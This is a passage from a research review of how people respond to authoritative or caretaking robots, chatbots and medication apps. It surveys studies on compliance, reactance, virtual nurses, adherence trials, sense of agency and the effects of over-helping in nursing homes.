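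Chang and colleagues also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. People who perceived more authority agreed to more requests, by about a tenth of a request for each point on the scale. The conversational behaviour lowered perceived authority, which slightly reduced compliance, but it increased compliance more in some other way. Chang and colleagues think their authority question may have measured the museum's authority instead of the robot's. They also suggest that people may have found the robot more empathetic, or more like a peer. The analysis can't establish that authority caused the agreement, because participants rated the robot's authority only after they had answered its requests.

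All the choices were also hypothetical. Nobody donated any money, and participants who agreed to a request only watched a 30-second video of an actor carrying it out.

### Reactance as an explanation

Reactance could explain why a robot in charge might lose influence. When a person believes he is free to choose and cares about the choice, an order threatens that freedom, and so does a speaker who seems to claim the right to give orders. The person becomes angry or defensive and wants the forbidden option more than before. Refusing restores his sense that the decision is his. On this account, Mr Hale might leave his tablet in the box because the app told him to take it, even if he had been about to take it anyway.

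In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine that they planned, for instance, to eat a burger or water the garden with a hose. A direct chatbot told them that they should not, and what they should do instead. A polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The direct version made people angrier and made them feel that their freedom was more threatened, and they were less inclined to follow its advice.

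That result is clearer than the one Hu and colleagues got from their smart display, where direct and polite instructions worked equally well. People show reactance only when something threatens a freedom they want to use, which may explain the difference. Hu's participants heard instructions for a programme they had agreed to follow, while Cox's chatbot contradicted a plan the user had just announced.

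The file-renaming experiment should therefore have triggered it strongly. The researchers promised people that they could leave, and the experimenter then pressed them to stay when they tried to go. But the human experimenter used the same kind of pressure as the robot and got nearly twice as many people to stay. A threat to freedom can't explain that difference unless people feel the threat less when it comes from someone they think is entitled to give orders.

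Saunderson attributes his result partly to the robot's lack of legitimacy. He argues that people accept an authority as legitimate when they share an identity or goals with it and trust it to help achieve them, and most of his participants had never met a social robot. He also raises the possibility that a robot in charge made people, especially men, feel that their autonomy was under threat. The two explanations differ because someone who thinks a robot has no right to instruct them may calmly ignore it, without wanting to do the opposite. Only a measure of anger or threat could distinguish them, and neither Haring and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues reported one.

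Some evidence also counts against reactance as a general explanation. In the museum study, more perceived authority went with more compliance. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes earlier results on robot authority as mixed, and cites an experiment in which people working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever of the two had authority. Reactance may well explain why people dislike blunt orders from a chatbot, but it doesn't explain all the results with robots.

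### What the robot asks for

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Cormier and colleagues compared a robot boss with a human boss, while Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot boss with a robot helper. A robot in charge can hold less authority than a human in charge and also be less persuasive than a robot that only helps. The second comparison is the useful one for an app designer, because an app can't become a human.

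The tasks also differ. Someone renaming files can comply by continuing, but has to argue in order to leave. In the memory tests, participants had to decide whose answer was more likely to be right, which is closer to deference. They could easily refuse by keeping their first answer, and they had little reason to defer, because a robot's role as experimenter is no evidence that it remembers sequences well. Authority is probably more useful for keeping people at a task than for changing their minds.

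People seem willing to let a robot make decisions when it is visibly good at making them. In the manufacturing experiments reported in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) found that an autonomous robot could allocate tasks better than a human worker, and that people preferred to give it control. Calling a robot the leader may have much less effect. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites research in which participants did not see robots as leaders even when researchers introduced them as leaders.

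Requests from an unfamiliar robot are different again, because the listener has to work out why it is asking. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of two robots making requests and asked whether they would comply. One robot, TIAGo, has a roughly human upper body, and the other, the Turtlebot, is a small box on wheels.

| Request | Would comply with TIAGo | Would comply with the Turtlebot |
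|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot out during a fire alarm | 93% | 79% |
| Hand over a driving licence or other ID | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% |

The type of request affected people's willingness to comply far more than the type of robot did. The more imposing robot was more persuasive only in the fire, where some participants said its broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide. For the other two requests, people were more willing to help the small robot, which some called "cute", and they preferred a friendly voice. In the fire, a "robotic" voice was persuasive because it conveyed that the situation was serious.

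These are predictions that a small sample of people recruited at a university made after watching a video. Still, they fit the idea that people accept authority when it suits the problem, and they suggest that a firm nurse persona might work better in an emergency than for a daily reminder. But none of these teams tested the same difference in authority on all three kinds of task, so differences between the robots, countries and measures could explain the pattern instead.

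### Adding warmth to authority

Taking a daily tablet is not quite like any of these tasks. Mr Hale has already agreed to the treatment, as the participants had agreed to rename files, but he can ignore the app without having to argue with it. If he has a reason for skipping the dose that morning, an order to take it contradicts his plan in the way Cox's direct chatbot did, and relying on authority alone is likely to work badly.

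It is unclear whether warmth would remove that resistance, and the closest experiments had conflicting results. Cox and colleagues review two studies that combined controlling language with social cues, the humanlike signals that make a machine seem more like a social partner. Ghazali and colleagues found that commands about diet provoked more reactance as text than from a robot with non-verbal cues. Roubroeks and colleagues, who studied advice about sustainability, found instead that more social cues increased reactance, particularly when the language was controlling. Perhaps a face softens an order when people see the face as friendly, and otherwise makes the order feel more like one from a person. But social cues don't necessarily convey warmth, since a robot can look at someone and nod without seeming to care about them.

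Other studies varied the robot's warmth but not its authority. Houser (2018), in *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance*, describes an experiment in which 58 young adults had to name the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. They did better under a "mean" robot than under a "nice" one. Cox and colleagues also cite an exercise study in which impolite robots made people feel more competitive and work harder. Both studies measured effort at a task people had already accepted, not obedience to an unwelcome instruction. They do suggest that designers shouldn't assume adding warmth will make people try harder.

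People also commonly show little resistance when a machine claims no authority. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), four-legged virtual characters tried to persuade people to do things such as throw away rubbish. Average reactance stayed below 3 on a seven-point scale in every condition, including one in which the animal only barked. The study had no commanding version for comparison, so it can't show whether the characters' expressiveness kept resistance low.

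Warmth did better in Saunderson's earlier work. In a study he described to Popular Science, a robot's emotional appeals, such as "I'll be happy if you do this", persuaded people more than claims of competence, such as "I can count perfectly", even though participants knew that the robot had no such feelings. A parental persona could easily use the same kind of appeal, but "I only want you to be well" may persuade by making a refusal feel unkind rather than by making an order feel acceptable.

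A designer might also reduce resistance without warmth, by reminding people that they are free to refuse. Cox and colleagues cite research by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found requests ending with such a reminder less threatening than either direct or polite requests, and complied with them more often. Some of the polite messages in Cox's own experiment included similar phrases, such as "I respect your choice", so their friendlier tone may have had little to do with their success. An experiment on caretaking personas would need to vary the reminder separately, comparing "Take your 8 o'clock tablet now" with "Take your 8 o'clock tablet now, but it's up to you", and then adding "sweetheart" to each.

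## How patients and older adults respond to nurse and caregiver robots

Most of the robots in the obedience experiments asked for things that mattered little to the listener. A nurse robot talks to patients about their own health, usually after they have agreed on a treatment with a doctor. Adherence is how closely a patient follows such a plan. Mr Hale adheres to his plan if he takes his usual tablet after a reminder. If he started a second tablet that nobody had mentioned before because the app told him to, he would be following a new instruction with only the app's advice to go on. Nearly all the evidence for health benefits concerns adherence, and there is very little on how people respond when a machine tells them to do something new.

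### A virtual nurse at the bedside

Patients can like a virtual nurse very much. *Taking the Time to Care* (Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack, 2009) describes an animated nurse that patients at Boston Medical Center used from their beds before going home. The nurse appeared on a touch screen on a wheeled stand and went through a booklet listing the patient's diagnosis, medicines and appointments, pointing at each item as she spoke. She was called Louise or Elizabeth and wore a hospital badge, and the booklet's cover showed pictures of her and the patient's doctor side by side.

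Nineteen patients, who were going home with an average of ten medicines, tried the system. Of these, 74% said they would rather get their instructions from the virtual nurse than from a doctor or nurse, and 16% had no preference. Their most common reason was time. Sessions averaged 40 minutes, while a hospital discharge typically takes less than eight, and one patient said that "doctors are always in a hurry". The preference may therefore have more to do with rushed staff than with the nurse persona. In an earlier test, 30 people who were not in hospital acted as patients, and only about a third preferred the virtual nurse.

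Unusually, the study varied the nurse's warmth while keeping her role the same. Half of the patients, chosen at random, met a version that made small talk, joked and responded sympathetically, and the others met a version that gave only the information. Both versions had the badge and the hospital background. Patients found the information more useful when it came from the warmer nurse. They also felt that she cared more about them, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both results are tentative because each group had only nine or ten patients, and neither measures whether patients followed the nurse's advice.

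Some patients seemed to gain control. When Louise listed muscle pain as a side effect of one drug, a patient recognised the symptom and said, "I need to tell my doctor to take me off that." Another said that he sometimes stopped taking his medicines after a while and that the advice would help. Louise had encouraged one patient to question a treatment and another to stick to it, probably because both had learned something about their drugs. Patients could ask for more detail, but they replied by touching buttons, most of which offered only "OK", "Yes", "No" or "What?". The system passed any issues it could not resolve to a human nurse, an average of 2.4 per patient.

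Users of the virtual nurse said they would follow its directions, but the study ended before anyone could check whether they did. Northeastern University reported that a trial with a target of 750 patients began in autumn 2008. The trial's main purpose was to test whether the virtual nurse reduced readmissions, but the report, written when 220 patients had taken part, gave early results on ease of use and preference. There was good reason to expect a benefit, because return visits to hospital had fallen by 30% in an earlier trial of 749 patients, in which human nurses used the same kind of booklet as part of a redesigned discharge process. The team wanted to automate that process because it took up to an extra hour of a nurse's time for each patient.

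### Automated calls and reminders

Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, argue that AI systems able to hold a spoken conversation could help clinics that are short of staff and time reach more patients. Without such systems, many patients would get no call after they go home. For a patient who lives alone and is unsure about a new prescription, an automated call may be much better than none, even if a call from a human nurse would be better still.

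Medication adherence was better in several trials of AI tools. According to the review *Digital interventions in medication adherence* (2025), insulin adherence was 32.7% higher among people with type 2 diabetes who used a conversational voice application. Another trial tested a phone app that reminded stroke patients to take their anticoagulants and used the camera to confirm that they had swallowed them. All of the patients with the app adhered, compared with half of the control group, but the trial had only 28 participants. In a 24-week trial of schizophrenia patients, a similar system raised adherence by 17.9% compared with a form of direct observation.

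Reported gains have been smaller in larger programmes. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for monitoring medication adherence among cardiovascular disease patients* (2026) describes a pharmacy programme covering 10,477 people, in which adherence rose by 5.9% for blood-pressure drugs, 7.9% for cholesterol drugs and 6.4% for diabetes drugs. Gains of that size could prevent a lot of illness across a large population. According to the same review, studies differ too much in their starting points, lengths and comparison groups for their results to be directly comparable.

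Automated nurse-style calls have not always improved adherence. In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) tested an automated caller with people who had an irregular heartbeat. It was scheduled to contact each patient seven times over six months to explain the condition and ask about symptoms, medicines and visits to the doctor. If a patient reported poor health or low confidence in a medicine, a researcher phoned within two days and arranged medical care if necessary. Neither adherence nor quality of life differed significantly between these patients and those who received only their usual care.

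The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The researchers had planned to recruit 385 people but stopped at 103 because another organisation bought the company that supplied the technology. They delivered the remaining contacts by text message and email. Quality of life rose from 69.9 to 79.9 on a 100-point scale among patients who received the calls, but this improvement was not significantly larger than the control group's. Patients completed four of the seven contacts on average and described 88% of the completed ones as useful.

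None of these results shows that a nurse persona improves adherence. The trials compared a whole service with usual care or another kind of supervision, so the benefit could have come from the reminders, the information or patients' knowledge that they were on camera. Newer research has the same limitation. Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, compared a chatbot with traditional patient education, and the two differ in much more than role. To measure the role's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same reminders at the same times and call the sender a nurse in only one group.

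### A robot that recommends something new

*I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults* (Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing a new instruction. The researchers invited 30 people aged 60 to 80 to a laboratory in Plymouth, England, furnished like a living room. Participants filled in a questionnaire about symptoms such as tiredness or dry skin. An actor playing a pharmacy assistant then gave each participant two coloured boxes that stood for food supplements, without explaining what was in them. The actor said Nao, the small humanoid robot used in several of the obedience experiments, was acting as a professional health adviser and would answer their questions.

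The robot gave all participants information about the two supplements, such as their benefits and the recommended dose. With half of them, it then recommended a third supplement that the assistant had not provided. It told them to fetch the box from a cabinet and said it had based the recommendation on their symptoms. The researchers had left the room, and the robot ran the conversation by itself.

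The 15 people who received the recommendation rated the statement "I would have taken the suggested supplement/vitamin if these were true" on a seven-point scale. Their average answer was somewhat above the midpoint, though the study does not report how many agreed. Few objected to a robot giving such advice. Giorgi and colleagues call this measure compliance, but it records only what people thought they would do. Nobody could comply, because the assistant had told them not to swallow anything. No human adviser made the same recommendation, so it is unclear whether people were more or less willing to follow a robot than a person.

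Recommending an extra supplement did not seem to damage trust. Participants rated how much they would trust a robot's advice on supplements before and after the conversation, and the average hardly changed in either group. Giorgi and colleagues had expected trust to rise among people who received only information, because earlier research suggested that people prefer information to recommendations, but they acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect such differences. They also conclude that people who trusted the robot more were more likely to comply. However, they base this on average trust and average willingness both being fairly high, which doesn't show that the same people were high on both.

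Participants were more cautious about prescription drugs. After the conversation, their trust in a robot's advice on these drugs dropped by about 0.7 points on average. The drop was statistically significant among those who had received only information (from 4.5 to 3.5) but not among those who had received a recommendation. The researchers suggest that a robot that takes the initiative may seem more expert and so keep people's trust. This is possible, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

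As in the file-renaming experiment, some of the robot's authority may have come from a person, here the assistant who introduced it. Giorgi and colleagues say they don't know how people would have responded without that introduction.

### Liking a robot without treating it as a nurse

Older people can feel at ease with a robot without believing that it belongs in a carer's role. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues had 35 people in Germany, aged 78 on average, talk to an unfamiliar person and to Navel, a robot 72 centimetres tall with large, expressive eyes. A hidden operator chose the robot's replies from a script. The conversations included personal questions, such as how satisfied participants were with their lives.

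Facial-recognition software classified 14 people as happy for more than half of their conversation with the robot, and 13 for more than half of their conversation with the human. However, the software often mislabelled people as sad or disgusted when they were concentrating. Average heart rates tended to be slightly lower with the robot. The researchers suggested that people were more relaxed with it, but the heart-rate difference is weak evidence for this because it was not statistically significant. Nothing in the results suggests that talking to the robot was especially stressful.

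Almost all participants (33 of 35) found the robot friendly, but few wanted to touch it or have its attention. One wrote that it was "not a substitute for a human conversation partner", and another that its "childish appearance and non-childish questions do not match". This mismatch is nearly the reverse of elderspeak, because something that looked like a child was asking an adult the questions a nurse or doctor might ask. A cute appearance may reduce tension but make it harder for a robot to have a nurse's authority. Yamamoto and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed the robot's advice.

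Older adults value competence in a robot, but not all of them put it first. In *Older Adults' Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions* (Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025), 23 older adults played a mental game with two robots at once. One robot gave accurate answers and corrected the other, which kept making mistakes. Participants trusted the accurate robot more and were more willing to use it, but many favoured whichever robot looked nicer or liked the error-prone one because its mistakes made it seem human. People who choose a nurse robot for its charm may end up with one that gives worse advice.

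Care workers and relatives may also have views on how a robot should persuade. Getson and Nejat (2024), in *Care Providers' Perspectives on the Design of Assistive Persuasive Behaviors*, used the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion to design ten ways for the robot Pepper to encourage older adults to take part in mental activities. Eighteen professional and informal caregivers of older adults watched short videos and rated how convincing each approach was. They preferred praise combined with emotion, and emotion combined with an appeal to commitment, which relies on people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done.

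These ratings fit Saunderson's finding that robots persuade people better with emotional appeals than with claims of competence. An appeal to commitment also suits adherence well, since Mr Hale did agree to take his tablet. But Getson and Nejat surveyed carers, who normally do the persuading. Some older adults may find the same praise patronising, particularly from a robot with a sing-song voice, and the survey can't measure how many would.

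### Forcing medicine on an unwilling patient

A robot nurse raises a harder problem when the patient refuses treatment. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues asked people to consider a story set in 2035. The nurse is a woman called Lena in some versions and a robot called Lena-Med in others. A patient refuses a medicine, and a doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse has reason to think the drug is helpful but not absolutely necessary, and either gives it by force or disobeys the doctor and respects the refusal.

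An anthropologist first read 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, a version in which the robot uses force. Most reacted with fear or dislike, chiefly because the patient had lost control. Many focused so much on this that they forgot a robot was involved. Residents who needed the most care were slightly less disturbed, and some supposed they "would get used to anything". When asked about a human nurse doing the same, some residents thought it would be worse because the nurse would knowingly violate the patient's wishes. Many others preferred a human because they could ask for an explanation or appeal to the nurse's sympathy.

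Laakasuo and colleagues then ran four experiments. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the nurse's conduct on a seven-point moral scale. They report 2,150 participants in total, but the samples they analysed in the four main experiments add up to 1,883. In the first experiment, 135 people at a public library judged the robot nurse about one point more harshly than the human nurse for using force, but judged the two about equally for respecting the refusal.

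The other experiments tested possible explanations:

| What the researchers varied | People in the analysis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whether colleagues considered the nurse competent | 981 | People judged a robot that used force more harshly than a human who did, whether or not the nurse was competent |
| Whether the patient died the next day of a sudden illness | 267 | A death lowered ratings of the nurse, but the robot that used force still did worse than the human |
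| Whether the doctor who gave the order was a human or an AI | 500 | The robot that used force did worse under either doctor, and people were most approving when a robot disobeyed an AI doctor |

People seem to tolerate coercive care less from a machine than from a person, and a belief that robots are clumsy or dangerous doesn't fully explain this. They don't appear to object to every decision a robot nurse makes, since they accepted one that sided with the patient. The interviews suggest that people tolerate coercion more from a human nurse because a patient can argue with her and hold her responsible. About two-thirds of the residents blamed the doctor or the programmer for the robot's actions, and residents were adamant that the robot itself was not responsible. Calling a robot a nurse may give it some of a nurse's influence, but people may still not let it override a patient as a human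 nurse can.

The experiments are a limited guide to how patients would behave. Participants judged what a nurse did to someone else, and people who condemn a forceful robot might still give in to one at their own bedside. In the story, the nurse could respect the patient only by disobeying the doctor, so some of the approval may reflect a liking for robots that can refuse bad orders. The drug was also not essential, and participants might have been less willing to condemn force if the patient had been in immediate danger. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which opinions varied with the seriousness of the illness and with whether a care robot repeated its request or used force.

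A medication app can repeat a reminder every five minutes, tell a daughter that her father has refused, or keep asking until he gives in. These tactics apply more pressure than a single request but don't use physical force. The experiments don't establish how much of this pressure people would accept.

### Tool, coach or advocate

People's views about how much control a machine should have may change as their abilities do. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, interviewed 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine who had memory problems, each accompanied by a relative who helped care for them. The researchers showed them illustrated stories about a household "bot". In one, the bot contradicts a woman who plays down her unsafe driving. In another, a man with memory problems tries to leave the house while his wife is out, and the bot locks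 the door and sends her a message.

The healthy participants mostly wanted a tool that stayed in the background and followed instructions. One man said an agent "can only do what you tell 'em". Many resisted having an agent at all, and some feared that accepting help would make them more likely to develop dementia. People like them may not welcome an assistant that introduces itself as a caregiver, simply because it implies they need care.

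Some participants valued the machine because it wasn't family. An 80-year-old woman thought a bot would be objective, unlike "a son who might be trying to take away your freedom". Another participant believed her 92-year-old mother-in-law might give up driving more readily for an agent than for relatives, because it was "like a stranger" and she would feel less embarrassed. If they are right, giving a machine a parental persona could remove one of its advantages, its distance from family quarrels.

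The participants with memory problems wanted a more active agent that would notice mistakes they missed, coach them, and speak up for their wishes to family, doctors and lawyers when they no longer could. One woman wanted to name the bot in her legal papers while she was still able to decide, much as she would make a will. But they also worried that it might "rat you out" by reporting their lapses to their children. An advocate uses its influence on other people to get what the person wants, whereas a bot that acts like a parent, for example by locking the front door, uses its power on the person.

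Several relatives, by contrast, wanted to control the agent, or at least to have the final say, because they felt responsible for what happened. An agent that seems like an advocate to the daughter who set it up could therefore seem like a guard to the father who lives with it. The study doesn't show how common these preferences are, because it was small, the agents were imaginary, and most participants came from senior centres in poorer districts of one city. The people with memory problems also answered in front of the relatives who cared for them, which may have made some more willing to accept help.

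Even an AI agent that only represents someone can start to look like an authority. In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) draw on their earlier studies of advance care planning, in which people record the medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. People who considered prototype AI representatives were wary of any that seemed to refine or reinterpret their wishes, and asked whether such a system would make their decision or the "right" one. Sim and Choo see the same problem in emotional support, where the AI also had no formal authority, but volunteers found that its very confident suggestions subtly took responsibility away from them.

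Sim and Choo also see benefits. A clear record of a patient's wishes could relieve a daughter deciding at a hospital bedside, and well-timed suggestions can ease some of the strain on a volunteer. To keep those benefits, they propose telling people what position an AI holds and where its authority ends. Mr Hale's app might tell him that it can remind him about tablets his doctor has prescribed but can't change his treatment, and that he can ask a named nurse if he wants to stop. They also suggest that fluent, emotional and humanlike responses may encourage people to defer. The warning is plausible, but their short position paper did not test whether plainly stating the app's limits would be enough to counteract a warm voice.

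## What instruction and over-helping do to a person's sense of control

A caretaking persona could leave an adult with less control in two ways, even if it has no formal authority. An instruction may briefly weaken his sense of agency, so that taking a tablet feels less like his own act. And if an assistant does too much for him over months or years, he may become less able to manage without it. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a driver who can no longer find her sister's house without her phone may still feel fully in control of the car.

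Psychologists have studied the momentary feeling of control mainly by having people press keys in a laboratory. The evidence on lost ability comes from care homes, families and recent experiments with chatbots.

### Measuring the feeling of control

The simplest measure is a rating. A participant presses a key, hears a tone and says how far she felt she caused it. But ratings depend on what people are willing to say about themselves, especially if the action hurt somebody. Many researchers therefore add an indirect measure, intentional binding, which relies on a quirk in how people perceive time. When people act voluntarily, they tend to judge the gap between the action and its effect as shorter than the gap between two events that they merely witness. Researchers calculate binding by subtraction:

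binding = judged interval after a passive event − judged interval after one's own action

Suppose a tone always comes 400 milliseconds after an event. A participant who only watches the event judges the gap to be 480 milliseconds. When she chooses a key and presses it, she judges the gap to be 420 milliseconds, so her binding, the difference between the two estimates, is 60 milliseconds. When somebody tells her which key to press, she judges the gap to be 450 milliseconds, so her binding is only 30. On the usual interpretation, the instruction has weakened her sense of agency.

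Some experiments leave out the passive event. They can still compare two kinds of action, because the same 480 would appear in both subtractions and cancel out, but they can't show whether either action produced any binding.

### Instructions from a person, a robot and a chatbot

*Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions* (Barlas, 2022) describes two experiments, first published in 2019, that compared instructions from a human and a robot. In the first, 60 people pressed a left or right key and judged the delay between the press and its effect. They chose the key themselves in some blocks of trials, while in others a person or a Nao robot called out "Left!" or "Right!" Barlas told half of the participants that the robot made its own decisions and the other half that its instructions were pre-programmed.

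People showed more binding and rated their control higher when they chose freely than when they were instructed. The results did not differ significantly by whether the human or the robot gave the instruction, or by whether people thought the robot was deciding for itself. A second experiment with 48 people, in which pressing the key changed the expression on a face, had the same result. Choice had a modest effect in both experiments, accounting for roughly 6 to 11% of the relevant variation.

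In the second experiment, people also felt more in control when the face turned pleasant than when it turned unpleasant or stayed neutral, even though the expression did not depend on who had picked the key. An assistant that says "Well done!" after every tablet might therefore make its user feel in control of a decision that the assistant made.

*Social influences on the sense of agency* (Edwards, 2025), a master's thesis from McMaster University, appears to conflict with Barlas on the effect of who gives the instruction. Edwards replaced the robot with an on-screen chatbot called Cogito, a floating blue figure with a slightly feminine synthetic voice. Forty psychology students judged the time between a key press and a tone, and another 40 rated how strongly they felt they had caused the tone.

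| Who chose the key | Average judged interval | Average control score |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 434 ms | 39.9 |
| The human experimenter | 457 ms | 30.8 |
| The chatbot | 466 ms | 29.4 |

Edwards squared the control ratings, which ran from 1 to 9, to get the scores analysed here. A longer judged interval means less binding, so the chatbot came last on both measures. Edwards had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a chatbot has less social presence than a person in the next chair and so should take away less control.

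However, the difference between the chatbot and the human was not statistically significant in either study. The thesis also reports a significant "linear trend" from free choice through human instruction to chatbot instruction, but this does not show that the chatbot was worse than the human. A test for a straight-line trend across three evenly spaced conditions gives the middle one a weight of zero, so it compares only free choice with chatbot instruction. Edwards's results are therefore compatible with Barlas's. Both found that instructions reduced the feeling of control, and neither showed that the source of the instructions mattered.

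The small gap in Edwards's averages could still be real, since 40 people are too few to detect a slight difference reliably. But it might come from timing. The chatbot always spoke 1.65 seconds into the trial, whereas the experimenter's timing varied naturally, and Edwards suggests that a fixed schedule may itself make people feel less in control. In Barlas's experiments, the robot was in the room with participants, which may have made its instructions feel more like a person's.

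Very little was at stake in these tasks, since participants chose between two keys and neither was better. Edwards cites an earlier experiment in which free choice increased binding when people had seven keys but not when they had three. An instruction probably reduces a person's sense of control more when they had a real decision to make, such as whether to put up with a drug's side effects.

### Orders to harm someone

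Orders affect people's feelings of responsibility more when the action has a victim. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided on each trial whether to give the victim a painful electric shock, and earned five cents per shock. In the other, the commander stood beside the agent and decided, and both earned the money.

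Agents judged the interval between key press and tone to be 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 under orders. They rated their responsibility at 89% when free and 41% when obeying. Commanders did not seem to gain the agency that agents lost. They judged the interval to be about the same whether they gave the order or just watched the agent choose, although they said afterwards that they had felt responsible.

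Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, showed that the effect occurs even when no experimenter is physically present. They ran a similar experiment online, in which a recorded voice gave the orders and 42 people could take small sums from a fictitious player. People again judged the interval to be longer under orders (370 milliseconds, against 348), and they felt much less autonomous.

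People who started with forced choices felt less autonomous when they could later choose freely than people who had chosen freely from the start. This suggests that instructions can affect how people feel about decisions they then make for themselves. The effect appeared only in the ratings, though, and the experiment was too short to show how long it lasts.

A medication reminder may have a smaller effect than these findings suggest. People who hurt someone for money have a reason to disown the act, but Mr Hale has no such reason to disown taking his tablet. The voice giving orders in Akyüz and colleagues' experiment also belonged to a person, whereas an app's orders come from a machine.

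### What binding measures

Intentional binding has become harder to interpret as a measure of control. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had pairs of students press virtual buttons using motorised arms that let them feel resistance. Each student worked alone, shared a cursor with the other student, or shared one with a computer that picked a button and pulled the student's hand towards it.

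On a scale from −3 to +3, students rated their own agency at an average of 2.6 when they worked alone, 0.2 with a human partner and −2.2 with the computer. Average judged intervals did not differ significantly between the three conditions, although binding should have fallen sharply when the computer took over if it measured the same feeling. Woolford and Suzuki argue that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the effect of a movement. A student whose hand the computer was moving could still feel the button go down and expect the tone.

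Their data also give some support to the older view. Among students working with a human partner, those who felt they were acting intentionally showed more binding than those who did not, and they also tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki's explanation also fits this result, since a leader can predict the movement better than a follower, but the experiment can't separate the effect of prediction from the effect of feeling in charge.

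In another study, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Le, Burke and Bayliss, in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, asked people to stop a growing circle before it turned red. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a program represented by a smiling face, which might stop the circle first. When participants stopped the circle themselves, they felt less in control if Bobby could have done it. Their ratings fell from 69 to 63 out of 100 in the first experiment and from 72 to 62 in the second, but binding was slightly stronger with Bobby.

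Bobby gave no instructions, but in the second experiment people felt less control when it was able to step in. When it only watched, they felt about as much control as when they were alone. A caretaking assistant might also reduce a person's sense of control just by being able to step in, whatever its tone. Mr Hale may not mind an app that records his tablets, but he may feel less in charge if it can also phone his daughter.

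Other results also cast doubt on binding as a measure of agency. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although better performance usually goes with a stronger feeling of control. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found less binding when people disobeyed an order about giving shocks than when they obeyed one. This is hard to explain if binding measures authorship, because refusing an order is a clear case of deciding for oneself. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that binding is not a good indicator of agency at all, since it occurs without intended actions and any extra effect of intention is small.

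Ratings are therefore the better of the two measures for judging a persona, although people may say what sounds good. In all of these experiments, ratings fell when someone or something else chose the action or could take it over. But a rating of who caused a tone leaves out much of what a caretaking persona might change. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, separates control over a decision, a movement and an outcome. Key-press experiments focus on movements and outcomes, whereas generative AI can influence people while they are still deciding. Mr Hale may be certain that he swallowed the tablet and still feel that the app decided he should.

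The experimenter, the robot and the chatbot in these experiments gave bare instructions such as "Press the left key", and no experiment compared these with the same instructions given warmly. Warmth might make an instruction feel like help with something the listener already wanted to do. It might also make refusal harder. The key-press studies give no reason to favour either prediction.

### Responsibility in a nursing home

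*The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, is the best-known study of what too much care does to people. In a Connecticut nursing home, the administrator gave a friendly talk to 91 residents on two floors. On one floor, the talk emphasised that residents were responsible for themselves and could decide matters such as how to arrange their rooms. They could choose a plant to look after and pick which night to see a film. On the other floor, the administrator told residents that the staff wanted them to be happy and were responsible for making the home pleasant. These residents also got a plant, but the nurses watered it, and the staff told them which night they would see the film.

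Three weeks later, 93% of the residents on the first floor had improved overall, according to Langer and Rodin's combined ratings, while 71% of those on the second had declined. Both talks were kind, and both floors got plants and films. The main difference was who was supposed to be in charge of the residents' lives. The study is relevant to caretaking personas because it suggests that kindness does not protect people from the effects of having others take over.

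The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Langer and Rodin assigned each talk to a whole floor, so any other difference between the floors, such as a better nurse, could have produced the result. They also combined the talk, the plant and the film, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

In a follow-up that became more famous than the experiment, Rodin and Langer reported in 1977 that seven of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died within eighteen months of the talks, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group. They described this difference as statistically significant, but they had miscalculated and published a correction in 1978. A standard test gives a probability of about 9% that a gap this large would arise by chance, above the usual 5% threshold, and the test does not account for residents having been assigned by floor. The study is therefore poor evidence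 that having choices helps people live longer.

A related experiment suggests that giving people control and then taking it away can harm them. Richard Schulz had students visit residents of a retirement home, and he let some residents choose when the visits took place or know about them in advance. These residents did better than the others while the visits lasted. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up, they found that these residents had declined after the visits stopped, while the others had stayed fairly stable. The study was small, but a company could do similar harm by withdrawing or changing an AI companion that people have built their week around.

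### Help with a puzzle

Jerry Avorn and Langer tested help more directly in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982). They randomly assigned 72 residents to three groups. One group got help with a simple jigsaw puzzle, another got only encouragement, and the third had no puzzle sessions. On a later puzzle, the residents who had received help did worse than those who had received only encouragement.

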